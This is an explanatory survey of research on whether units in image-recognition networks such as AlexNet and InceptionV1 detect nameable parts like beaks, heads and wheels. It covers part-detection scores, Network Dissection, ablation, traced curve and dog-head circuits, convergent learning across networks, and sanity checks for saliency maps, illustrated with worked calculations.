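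The score is average precision, another name for the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose the photographs contain five beaks. The unit's strongest detection is a beak, the second is a leaf, the third is another beak, and everything after that is wrong. At the first beak, all the detections so far are right, so the precision is 1. At the second beak, two out of three are right, which gives 0.67. The three beaks that the unit missed count as 0, so the average precision is

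(1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 33%.

One unit might respond to beaks that point left and another to beaks that point right. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also pooled the detections of several units and searched for the pool with the highest score. Layer 5 has 256 units and so 2²⁵⁶ possible pools, far too many to try, so they used a genetic algorithm. It started with random pools, combined the better ones, made random changes and repeated. They kept 200 pools at a time and ran the algorithm for 100 rounds.

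The search raised the average score in layer 5 from 22.7% to 27.3%. Pooling the same number of units with the highest individual scores gave 22.1%, worse than the single best unit. The best units for a part often detect the same examples of it, so adding more of them brings in extra mistakes and few new examples. Of the units the search chose, 57% were not among the top scorers.

### Thirty-four parts, and the beak's score

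Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as "emerged" if the best pool in layer 5 scored above 30%. The unit in the example above, which found two beaks out of five, would pass. Only 34 of the 123 parts met this threshold, which they called generous. A looser test required a pool to find more than half of the examples of a part and ignored its false detections, and 71 parts passed it. So for many parts, a group of units responds to most examples but also to many other things.

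They published a longer version in 2018 that dropped the smallest parts and kept 105. The two counts were again 34 and 71.

Some of the 34 are not what most people would call parts, such as the screen of a television and nine fronts or sides of buses, cars and trains. The 34 also include seven torsos, seven heads and three kinds of wheel. The results for birds below are from the full table of the 2016 version.

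| Bird part | Best single unit in layer 5 | Best pool in layer 5 | Units in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 55.9% | 60.9% | 29 |
| Head | 23.8% | 30.3% | 23 |
| Neck | 7.6% | 17.0% | 32 |
| Wing | 7.7% | 16.0% | 36 |
| Tail | 7.0% | 11.3% | 17 |
| Leg | 5.6% | 10.0% | 18 |
| Beak | 2.1% | 6.6% | 28 |
| Foot | 1.0% | 3.1% | 19 |
| Eye | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6 |

The best beak detector in the layer scored 2.1%, a pool of 28 units reached only 6.6%, and lower layers did worse. By this test, Hinton's prediction of "little beak detectors" was far off.

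However, the same error in position lowers the test score more for small parts than for large ones. If a beak's box is 20 pixels wide and 10 high, and the predicted box is the right size but off by 5 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically, the two boxes share 15 × 7 = 105 pixels and together cover 295. The overlap is 0.36, so the detection counts as wrong. For a torso of 100 by 50 pixels, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.81. In the 2018 version, the correlation between a part's size and its score was 0.7. This may mean that networks mostly learn large parts, but it may also mean that the units cannot place a small box accurately enough.

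Size can't fully explain the low scores for beaks. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested VGG16, a deeper network with smaller filters. One unit in the third of its five blocks of layers scored 11.0% for birds' eyes, which are usually smaller than their beaks. The best pool for beaks scored 2.3% in the same layer and 6.0% in any VGG16 layer they tested. Beaks may be harder to detect with a single unit because their shape varies with the species and the viewing angle, while eyes look round and dark from most angles.

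The network also had to recognise birds as only one of 20 kinds of object, so it may have scored low because it didn't need to detect beaks. But an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories scored slightly lower, at 5.5%. Unit 479 is in InceptionV1, not AlexNet or VGG16, so these scores don't show whether its label is accurate.

The test is too easy for large parts. The photographs are cropped to the object, so a torso is always in roughly the same place, and the box formula can largely predict the torso's box from the position of a peak alone. The table also covers layer 1, whose filters respond to edges and colours. Even there, a single unit combined with the formula scored 73.0% as a detector of bottle bodies. Ten of the 34 parts, including six torsos, already pass the 30% threshold in layer 1, so they are poor evidence of learned part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues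 also calculated the scores on the same photographs they used to fit the formulas and choose the pools, which inflates the scores further.

The evidence is stronger for heads and wheels. The best layer-1 unit for human heads scored 6.6%, while the best layer-5 unit scored 58.2%, and no pool scored higher. For bicycle wheels, the best pool rose from 14.9% in layer 1 to 63.2% in layer 5. One layer-5 unit responded to the wheels of cars, bicycles and buses. So some single units do detect nameable parts, though none detects beaks well.

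The amount of training data also affects the result. In the 2018 version, an AlexNet trained from random weights on only the small set of detection photographs averaged 18.2% for parts, compared with 24.2% for a network trained first on ImageNet. The pools in layer 1 of the 2016 network averaged about 13% with the same kind of help, so neither score should be measured from zero.

### Bird parts from groups of units

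Engineers can find beaks with a trained network even when its single units score low. Much of this work aimed to tell similar species apart, which can depend on the beak. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention two such projects from 2015. Xiao and colleagues sorted units into groups that responded to different parts of a bird. Simon and Rodner learned "constellations", typical arrangements of several units' activations across an image.

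A simple way to choose units for this purpose is to backpropagate each unit's activation to the pixels. In each photograph, the program finds the pixels that most affect the activation and takes their centre as the unit's location. It then keeps the units whose locations stay close to the same outlined part, such as the beak, across photographs.

If the method works, the network must carry information about where the beak is. But the chosen units may respond to the whole front of the head, in which case their responses would fall near the beak in every photograph. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues noted that such projects assume a connection between units and parts, and their study was meant to test this assumption.

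### Network Dissection

PASCAL-Part has labels for parts but none for textures or colours, so a unit that responds to fur would match none of its labels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a much broader collection, Broden, by merging several labelled image sets. It covers 584 objects, 234 parts, 468 kinds of scene, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

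The method compares every unit with every label. It runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each of the unit's maps to the size of the labelled image and marks the places where the activation is above the threshold. The score of unit *k* for concept *c* is the intersection over union,

IoU = (pixels in both the unit's marked area and the concept's area) / (pixels in either),

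where each count runs over the whole collection, except for images that have no labels of the relevant kind. There is no box formula and no pooling of units. If the best score of a unit is above 0.04, it counts as a detector for that concept.

Suppose the images contain 20,000 pixels, of which 200 belong to beaks. The unit's marked area is about 0.5% of the total, or 100 pixels. If 40 of those lie on beaks, then

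IoU = 40/(100 + 200 − 40) = 0.15,

and the unit is a beak detector. It would still be one with only 12 pixels on beaks, because 12/288 = 0.042. In that case, 88% of its strongest activity would be somewhere else. Twelve pixels is still far above chance, though. Beaks cover 1% of the images in this example, so a unit that ignored them would have about one pixel in the right place.

The threshold has to be low because the marked area is small. If a concept covers 2,000 of the 20,000 pixels, even a unit whose 100 marked pixels all lie on it scores only 100/2,000 = 0.05. The score therefore depends on both how precise a unit is and how many pixels its concept covers. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so their comparisons between networks are more reliable than their detector counts.

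They checked the automatic labels against people's judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes and the themes that workers had written for Zhou's study. New raters looked at 15 images per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The table gives the units for which raters agreed with the human-written theme, and how often they accepted each kind of phrase for those units.

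| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed theme | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

Automatic labels are least reliable in the first layer, where Broden has few suitable words. It includes colours and textures, but a person would call many first-layer units "horizontal lines" or something similar. A unit that responds to something outside Broden's list gets a wrong name or none at all. In layer 4, for example, the program labelled a horizontal-line unit "crosswalk".

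Colours and textures dominate layers 1 and 2, and more objects and parts appear in layer 5, which is the same order as in the earlier pictures. Training on scenes produced more detectors for high-level concepts than training on ImageNet did, in line with Zhou's result.

### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues' default assumption was that random combinations of a layer's units would detect beaks, lamps and other nameable features just as often as single units do. They assumed this because an earlier study had found no difference between single high-level units and random combinations of them.

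They tested it by rotating the layer. Take a layer with two units, one whose activation *b* is high for beaks and another whose activation *w* is high for wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

*r*₁ = (*b* + *w*)/√2 and *r*₂ = (*w* − *b*)/√2.

For a beak with *b* = 4 and *w* = 0, the new values are 2.83 and −2.83. For an equally strong wheel, they are 2.83 and 2.83. The first new unit has the same value in both cases, so it no longer distinguishes beaks from wheels, and neither new unit is a beak detector. No information is lost, because (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/√2 equals *b* exactly. If the next layer reverses the change in this way, the network's output for every photograph stays the same.

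Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. The number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell further the more they rotated the layer.

The original units line up with nameable concepts much better than random mixtures do, which is strong evidence against the default assumption. The rotated network is exactly as accurate, so accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. The activation function probably contributes. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the direction of a single unit a role in training that a random mixture lacks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, concludes that the units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of a basis (a set of directions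 that together describe everything in the layer).

Random mixtures are a weak comparison, however. The test doesn't show whether carefully chosen combinations would do better than single units, a question that later became central to research on polysemantic neurons. It also counts concepts at the lenient threshold of 0.04, so many of the detectors that disappear may not have been very selective to begin with.

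### Why the counts differ

For their 2018 version, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people to judge the units, partly because PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as door handles. The annotators judged units separately for each kind of object. For birds, for example, they saw the ten bird photographs that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted. They decided whether the regions consistently covered the same thing and, if so, named it.

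On average, about 7% of the units responded consistently to a part of the object. About another 10% responded to something else that the annotators could name, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most had no consistent theme. These results seem to directly contradict the earlier figures.

| Study | What a unit had to do | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | More than 75% of its 60 strongest images fit one theme of any kind | about 60% in each layer |
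| Bau and colleagues | Raters agree with a human-written theme of any kind | 76% in the last convolutional layer |
| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2018 version | Its ten strongest images of one kind of object highlight the same part | about 7% for each kind of object |

The first two studies judged each unit on the images that activated it most strongly in the whole collection. For a wheel unit, these would be pictures of wheels, so it would easily count as a detector. The third study would also judge the same unit on the ten bird photographs that activated it most, where it might respond weakly to a round eye in one picture and a curved branch in the next. It would then count as a detector for cars but not for birds. The first two studies also counted units that detect colours and textures, while the third counted only those that detect parts.

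The 7% is for a single kind of object, so some of the other 93% of units may detect parts of the other 15 kinds. The proportion of units that detect a part of any of the 16 kinds must lie between 7% and 100%, depending on how many units, like the one for wheels, detect parts of several kinds. If no units were shared, the 16 kinds would add up to 112% of the layer. For a bird recogniser, the 7% is the relevant figure because it is the proportion of units that respond consistently to some part of a bird, or about 18 units in a layer of 256.

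### Switching units off

None of these counts shows that a network uses its part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested this by ablation. They set one unit's map to zero, ran every photograph of a given kind of object through the network again, and computed

effect of the unit = average of (score with all units on − score with this unit off).

They called a unit discriminative for an object if its effect was more than twice the standard deviation of the effects of all 256 units. On average, nine units met this threshold for each kind of object. But because the threshold depends on the spread of the effects, about six of the 256 units would meet it even if the effects followed a bell curve around zero. Their plot for cars is more persuasive than the average because a few units have much larger effects than the rest.

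In 2016 they found that 5.5 of the nine units, or about 60%, were also good detectors of a part, with a score above 30% on their own. By the human judgements of 2018, the figure was 40%, still almost six times the 7% for units in general. Units that matter for recognising an object are therefore much more likely than others to respond to one of its parts. This may also explain why earlier researchers, who tended to look at the most striking units, got the impression that part detectors were common.

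The rest of the important units respond to patches that help recognition but have no everyday name. For bicycles, where the wheels are large, some respond only to the bottom of a wheel. For birds, unit 206 responds to the wing and tail together. The parts that matter also differ between animals. Five of the most important units for cats respond to parts of the head, while only one of those for horses does. More of the horse units respond to the legs and other parts of the body.

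A 2020 study from Bau's group linked single units to particular answers in a VGG16 trained on scenes. *Neuron Interpretation*, course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), describes how the study replaced hand-labelled images with a second network that marks objects in any photograph. Switching off a unit for snow lowered the VGG16's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. The study also found that units that matched a concept better tended to matter more to the network's answers.

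By contrast, Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that the most selective units are not the most important ones. Part of the disagreement may come from how importance is measured. If a network has 205 equally common categories, and switching off a unit lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points in one category and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.05 points. A unit that detects snow would look unimportant by that measure, although the network relies on it to recognize ski resorts. Switching off a unit that contributes a little to every category could lower overall accuracy far more, even if that unit detects nothing a person could name.

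Ablating units one at a time can also miss detectors that duplicate each other. Zhou's ImageNet network had fifteen units for dogs, so losing any one might hardly affect its answer. In another experiment, Bau's group avoided this problem by switching off several units together in a network that had learned to generate pictures of churches. Some of its units were active where it drew trees, and according to Feucht and Bau, switching off twenty of them removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on units for doors made the network draw extra doors, but only where a door would make sense, and never in the sky.

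## How part detectors are built from simpler features, and whether they recur from other random starts (2015 to 2021)

Switching off a unit can show whether a network needs it, but not why the unit responds to doors or wheels. The response depends on the unit's incoming weights, which are hard to interpret in the middle of a network because they connect it to other hidden units.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to work out, unit by unit, how part detectors are built from simpler features in InceptionV1, the network with a unit labelled "bird beaks". They called a group of features and the weights between them a circuit. In the slides for a talk that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. The first five layers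 have 1,056 units. If he meant those layers, the group understood about 850 of their units but only about a quarter of the network's other units, which include most of the part detectors.

### Ten curve units in layer 3b

Layer 3b, the network's fifth, has ten units that respond to curved lines and outlines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and his co-authors studied curves because they lie between edges, which almost everyone agrees networks detect, and features such as ears and faces, which many researchers doubted. They offered seven kinds of evidence:

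1. Feature visualisation: adjusting an image to activate one of the units reliably produces a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that activate a unit most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. Synthetic examples: computer-drawn curves activate a unit only near its preferred angle, while straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect.
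4. Joint tuning: as a photograph rotates, one unit's activation fades and the next unit's rises.
5. Incoming weights: the strongest ones form a recognisable procedure for finding curves.
6. Outgoing weights: the later units that depend most on the curve units respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. Hand-written replacement: units whose weights a person has set according to this explanation behave much like the learned ones.

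Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379, one of the ten, show clocks, so the photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks. To check, the group multiplied each incoming activation by its weight, which gives that input's contribution to the unit's total. The large contributions came from curves, both in the clock pictures and in others.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. Strong activations came mostly from curves, but they are rare. The unit is active at only 11% of positions, and usually weakly. When the group weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activity. They attributed the rest to noise and to mistakes in the sorting, because tracing the contributions to the unit's activation often revealed faint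 curves that Cammarata had missed. That may well be right, but the tracing uses the unit's own weights to decide whether a picture contains a curve, so it isn't an independent check.

According to Cammarata's labels, most curves were in images that activated the unit weakly or not at all. The group did not draw a precision-recall curve because labeling errors would have dominated it. Unit 379 therefore has no score comparable with the 2.1% that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues gave their best beak unit.

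### What the drawn curves showed

To measure tuning, the researchers wrote a program that draws curves at any angle and radius, and recorded each unit's activation for every combination. The best of these simple line drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference.

Each unit activates most strongly at one angle, and its activation falls off on either side in a bell shape. The bell is wider for tighter curves, which makes sense because a tight curve contains many directions, and a full circle contains all of them. A straight edge, which is like a curve with an infinite radius, activates a unit only partially and only within a narrow band of angles.

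Corners helped to distinguish a unit's response to curves from its response to other shapes with the right slant. A corner activated a unit when one side lay along the unit's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. Rounding the corner raised the activation further.

The measurements also exposed two weaknesses. Barely noticeable changes in angle or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The ten units also cover the circle unevenly. With even spacing they would be 36 degrees apart, but layer 3b has two large gaps. Units that respond to two different angles partly fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found more curve detectors there by looking at combinations of units.

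### From lines to curves

These units build on edge filters in the first layer. Most of these filters come in pairs with opposite signs, like the second edge unit that a designer would have to add to Hinton's. Many second-layer units take positive input from both filters in a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is brighter. Hinton's beak unit lacked this step, so it would miss a pale beak against dark leaves.

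In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to lines. Others respond to tiny curves by combining short edges at slightly different angles. Layer 3a has units for larger curves, and these and line units supply much of the input to the ten curve units in layer 3b.

A grid of five by five weights connects each early curve unit to each later one. The network does not store most of these grids directly. The signal first passes through a narrow intermediate layer, so the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together:

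grid from *i* to *j* = Σₘ (weight from *i* to *m*) × (grid from *m* to *j*),

where *m* runs over the units of the intermediate layer. This ignores a ReLU between the two steps, so the result is an approximation.

If the early unit and the later one respond most strongly to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form an arc. The later unit is active when the early one detects a piece of curve at each point along that arc. If the early unit responds most strongly to the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative.

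A small calculation with made-up numbers shows what the negative weights do. The early curve units in 3a have a flaw, which is that they also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. Suppose an early unit's activation is 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the reversed one, and the arc crosses five cells of the grid, with weights of +1 from the unit for the same angle and −1 from the unit for the opposite angle. The right curve gives

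5 × 1 − 5 × 0.3 = 3.5.

The reversed curve gives

5 × 0.3 − 5 × 1 = −3.5,

which ReLU turns into 0. With only the positive weights, the reversed curve would have given 1.5. The ten units in layer 3b do in fact lack the weak second response.

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) pointed out that if one curve unit prefers an angle 90 degrees from another's, its grid is approximately the other's grid turned by 90 degrees. Rotating the picture therefore has nearly the same effect as swapping the units around, a property called equivariance. Convolution builds in the corresponding property for shifts, but nothing in InceptionV1's design does so for rotation. The researchers chose examples with clean weights and even spacing, so other circuits are likely to be messier. The curve units also have many smaller incoming weights whose role the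 researchers did not understand.

The hand-written replacement tests whether the explanation left out anything essential. Olah's group wrote a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these with InceptionV1's own units and found that their activations were similar across a range of angles and radii. Hinton said that wiring a bird recogniser by hand would take forever, but this program went only as far as curves, and Olah's group had a trained network to copy from. The comparison used drawn curves, and the smaller weights might matter more in photographs, which contain fur, shadow and clutter.

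### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred kinds of dog, so detecting dogs' heads should help a network tell them apart. Olah and Cammarata's group traced a circuit across four layers of InceptionV1 that detects these heads by combining features such as eyes, snout and fur. One set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. The two paths run side by side for three layers, with negative weights between them. Units at the end of the circuit take positive input from both paths and respond to a head facing either way.

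Suppose the left path has an activation of 3 for some picture and the right path 1. If each path subtracts the other's activation, then

left = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and right = ReLU(1 − 3) = 0,

and the final unit receives 2 + 0 = 2. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might activate both paths at 3. Both differences are then 0, and so is the final sum. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a circuit of this kind is more selective than one that adds up doggy features wherever they appear. The researchers had expected that gradient descent might settle for the simpler solution, and were somewhat surprised that it hadn't.

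The positions of the weights matter too. Some units respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights from head units are positive only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the regions of positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so the snout ends up in the same place for both. The separation isn't complete, because eyes, fur and other parts also influence the final units through more direct connections.

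In his slides, Olah asked whether unit 409 in layer 4b, which seems to detect dog heads, might instead detect snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The synthetic images for the unit contain a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which supports the head interpretation. He also reported a more direct test of the circuit, in which removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as the explanation of the circuit predicts.

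Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved a theorem that makes such mirrored pairs less surprising. Suppose a network gives exactly the same output for every photograph and its mirror image. Flipping all its first-layer filters then leaves its output unchanged, because the new network gives the original's output for the mirrored photograph. If the outputs also determine the weights, apart from harmless changes such as the order of the units, the flipped filters must be the original ones in a different order. Each filter therefore either has a mirrored partner or is its own mirror image. The theorem also covers other symmetries and later layers, showing that some choice of weights computes the same outputs and has the symmetry in every layer. InceptionV1's outputs are at best roughly the same for mirrored photographs,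 so the theorem does not prove that the dog-head pairs had to form.

### Windows above, wheels below

Layer 4c of InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cars. Its weights from window units in the layer below are positive at the top of its grid, and its weights from wheel units are positive at the bottom. Like Hinton's head unit, it therefore responds to where the parts are as well as whether they are present. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several units that mainly detect dogs.

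Tracing circuits like these by hand is slow. The group expected the curve family to take a week, and it took months. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) automated part of the work by scoring the connections between units in ResNet50, a deeper network. For one photograph, their method extracted 20 circuits, each meant to correspond to one visual concept. A person still has to decide what the units in each circuit respond to.

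### Hinton's bird beside the traced circuits

| Hinton's hand-wired scheme | Closest counterpart in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|
| Edge units take input from pixels | Edge filters in the first layer, mostly in pairs with opposite signs |
| A beak unit combines two lines that meet | Triangle units in layer 3a combine line units |
| An eye unit combines edges in a rough circle | Small circle and eye units in layer 3a combine early curve and circle units |
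| A head unit combines a beak and an eye in the right positions | Dog-head units combine eyes, snout and fur, with separate paths for left and right |
| A bird unit combines head, foot and wing | A car unit combines windows above with wheels below |

The eye detector matches Hinton's account best, except that the network builds its circles from small curves instead of directly from edges. The head detector also matches well, although it detects a dog's head instead of a bird's, and Hinton's single head unit would need a second, mirrored unit for birds facing the other way.

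Hinton's beak example remains an illustration. Triangle units show that training can produce something like his "pointy thing" from lines, but later layers seem to use them mostly to detect several edges at once or, together with other units, the outlines of objects. The unit labelled "bird beaks" is five layers further on, in 4d, and none of these circuits connects it to the triangle units. A car unit made from windows and wheels shows that a network can assemble an object from its parts. This makes Hinton's final step plausible for birds but doesn't demonstrate it.

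His sketch also relies almost entirely on outlines, while the trained network uses a good deal of colour and texture. For example, layer 3b has units that detect fur parting in a particular direction. These units combine simpler fur units and are likely to be useful for telling dogs apart.

### Four networks from four random starts

All these circuits come from one trained network, and another random start might have led to different ones. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already compared four networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks used AlexNet's design without its split between two processors, which would have imposed groups of units on every network. After training on ImageNet, the four were almost equally accurate, with the top guess correct for 58.65% to 58.84% of new photographs.

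Unit 151 in one network has no reason to resemble unit 151 in another. Reordering the units of a layer, along with their outgoing weights, leaves every answer unchanged, and the random start determines the order. So for each unit in the first network, Li and colleagues searched the same layer of the second network for the unit with the most similar activations. They measured similarity by correlation:

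*r* = average of [(*X* − mean of *X*) × (*Y* − mean of *Y*)] / (spread of *X* × spread of *Y*),

where *X* and *Y* are the two units' activations at the same position in the same photograph. A value of 1 means that the activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
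| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In each layer, the best-matched units had nearly perfect counterparts. The photographs that activated the matched units most strongly also looked alike, as did their deconvnet projections. But by the fourth layer, such well-matched units were a small minority. In Zhou's counts, the proportion of part detectors in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet was highest around that layer, so the features most relevant to beaks appear where the networks differed most.

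Li and colleagues also paired units one-to-one, so that no two units could share a partner. For many units this changed nothing, but for others the match became much worse. The researchers suggested that networks may have different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, one of the six must pair with an almost unrelated unit.

The correlations in the table probably understate how closely units that detect small parts resemble each other. Two units could respond to the same beaks, one most strongly at the tip and the other where the beak meets the head. On a 13 by 13 map their peaks might fall in neighbouring cells, and comparing the maps cell by cell would then show little correlation.

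Correlation can also make two units seem more alike than they are. Olah and Cammarata's group gave the example of a unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies, whose activations would correlate on ordinary photographs although the features are different. The group therefore did not consider earlier work on correlated units conclusive.

### The same unit or the same space

A unit without a match may still correspond to a combination of units in the other network. Suppose the first network has a beak unit with activation *b*, and the second mixes *b* evenly with other, unrelated features of equal strength across *k* units, as in Bau's rotation experiment. The correlation between *b* and each of the *k* units is then 1/√*k* in size, which is 0.71 for two units, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. The table counts only correlations above 0.5 as matches, so the beak unit loses its match once *b* is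 spread over four units. Yet the right weighted sum of those four units gives *b* exactly, so the two networks have the same space of features but divide it differently among their units.

To look for shared spaces, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of another. They minimised

(prediction errors)² + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values of the weights),

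where the second term favours predictions that use few units. If each unit had an exact partner, one nonzero weight would be enough. If the second network had mixed up the whole layer, the prediction would need nearly all of it.

The first two layers fell in between, with each prediction using an average of 4.7 units in the first and 2.5 in the second. At moderate settings, the penalty that limited the number of units raised the error only slightly. With *λ* at 0.001, the error rose from 0.170 to 0.172 in the first layer and from 0.372 to 0.392 in the second, compared with no penalty. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn the same small spaces but represent them with different units.

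That conclusion is much less certain for the layers where part detectors appear. In the fourth layer, the prediction error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.423 with the best penalty. The strongest penalty, which pushes the weights towards zero, gave an error of 0.488, so even the best prediction was only slightly better than one that used almost nothing from the other network. Li and colleagues did not know whether the networks had learned different features there or whether their procedure had failed to find the right weights. The table of unmatched units shows that individual part detectors often have no close match in a network trained from another random start, and the prediction experiment doesn't establish that the space they belong to recurs.

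### Curve and frequency detectors in other designs

A family of units can recur in another network even when its members don't match one by one. If one network has ten curve units that prefer 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on, and another has ten that prefer 18, 54, 90 degrees and so on, each unit's preferred angle falls midway between those of two units in the other network. A correlation test might show poor matches, though both networks detect curves at every angle.

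Olah and Cammarata's group found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. They found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on scenes, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch. They identified the units mainly by inspection and called this evidence anecdotal. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* describes a network that was deliberately changed so that half of its units had 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but it still learned units for curves, object boundaries and parted fur that resembled InceptionV1's.

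*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) made a more detailed comparison for a less obvious feature. Fifteen units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other, each at its own angle. A hummingbird's small head feathers against an out-of-focus background have this pattern. The units mainly help later ones find object boundaries. Of the 20 units in layer 3b most strongly connected to them, eight detect some kind of boundary.

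To see how the network builds these detectors, the study approximated the incoming weights by two products:

weight from unit *i* at position *p* ≈ *u*ᵢ*s*ₚ + *v*ᵢ*t*ₚ.

Here *u* and *v* are lists of positive numbers, one for each unit in an earlier layer, and *s* and *t* are small maps of positive and negative numbers. The list *u* picks out units that respond to fine patterns, and *v* picks out units that respond to coarse ones. Where *s* is positive, *t* is negative, so each detector adds fine detail on one side and subtracts it on the other. All the detectors use the same two groups of units, and only the maps rotate from one detector to the next.

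Similar detectors appeared as single units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and each network had a family of them whose slightly different preferred angles together covered the full circle. They lay between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers in all three, compared with 33% in InceptionV1. The weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 also split into a fine and a coarse group with nearly opposite maps. Because the way of building the feature recurred too, the similarity is less likely to be a chance resemblance between pictures. An AlexNet trained on scenes also had a few candidate units, which suggests that ImageNet's particular categories are not essential.

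These networks differed in design as well as in their random starts, so the comparison shows that the feature appears despite large changes, but not how often it would fail to appear if only the start changed. The detectors are also early features, found in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. Li and colleagues found a match above 0.5 for 63% of the units in that layer, compared with 8% two layers later.

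## Tests of whether the pictures can be trusted (2018 to 2025)

From 2018, several groups tested how much pictures of a network's workings depend on what the network has learned, and whether the pictures help people predict what a unit will do.

### Pictures from networks with random weights

If a picture shows what training put into a network, it should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that most affect the network's answer. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, in 17 stages from the output down to the first layer, and redrew the maps after each stage. One of their photographs showed a junco, a small bird.

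| Method | What it computes | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of a category's score for each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | The sum of the last convolutional layer's maps, each weighted by its average effect on the score | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, but blocking every negative signal at the ReLU steps | The map stays almost the same |
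| Gradient × input | The slope multiplied by the pixel's value | The bird stays visible, but the signs change |

Guided backpropagation combines the rules of ordinary backpropagation and Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, so it blocks the backward signal wherever a unit was off or the signal is negative. It produced much the same picture of a junco for an untrained network as for a trained one that classified the bird correctly.

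Multiplying the slopes by the photograph puts the photograph into the result, whatever the slopes are, which explains the last row of the table. A black pixel with the value 0 gives 0 even if its slope is random, so a white digit on a black background keeps its outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. On new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. Yet the guided backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit as evidence, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

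Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph. Take a patch of two pixels with the values 0.8 and 0.6, and four random filters: (1.4, −0.2), (0.2, 1.4) and the same two with their signs reversed. The first filter gives

1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1,

and (0.2, 1.4) also gives 1. The reversed filters give −1, so ReLU turns them off. The average of the two active filters is (0.8, 0.6), which is the patch itself. With a great many random filters the same thing happens for any patch. Each active filter that leans away from the patch in one direction has an equally likely partner that leans the other way, so those differences cancel, while the filters that would cancel the patch are off.

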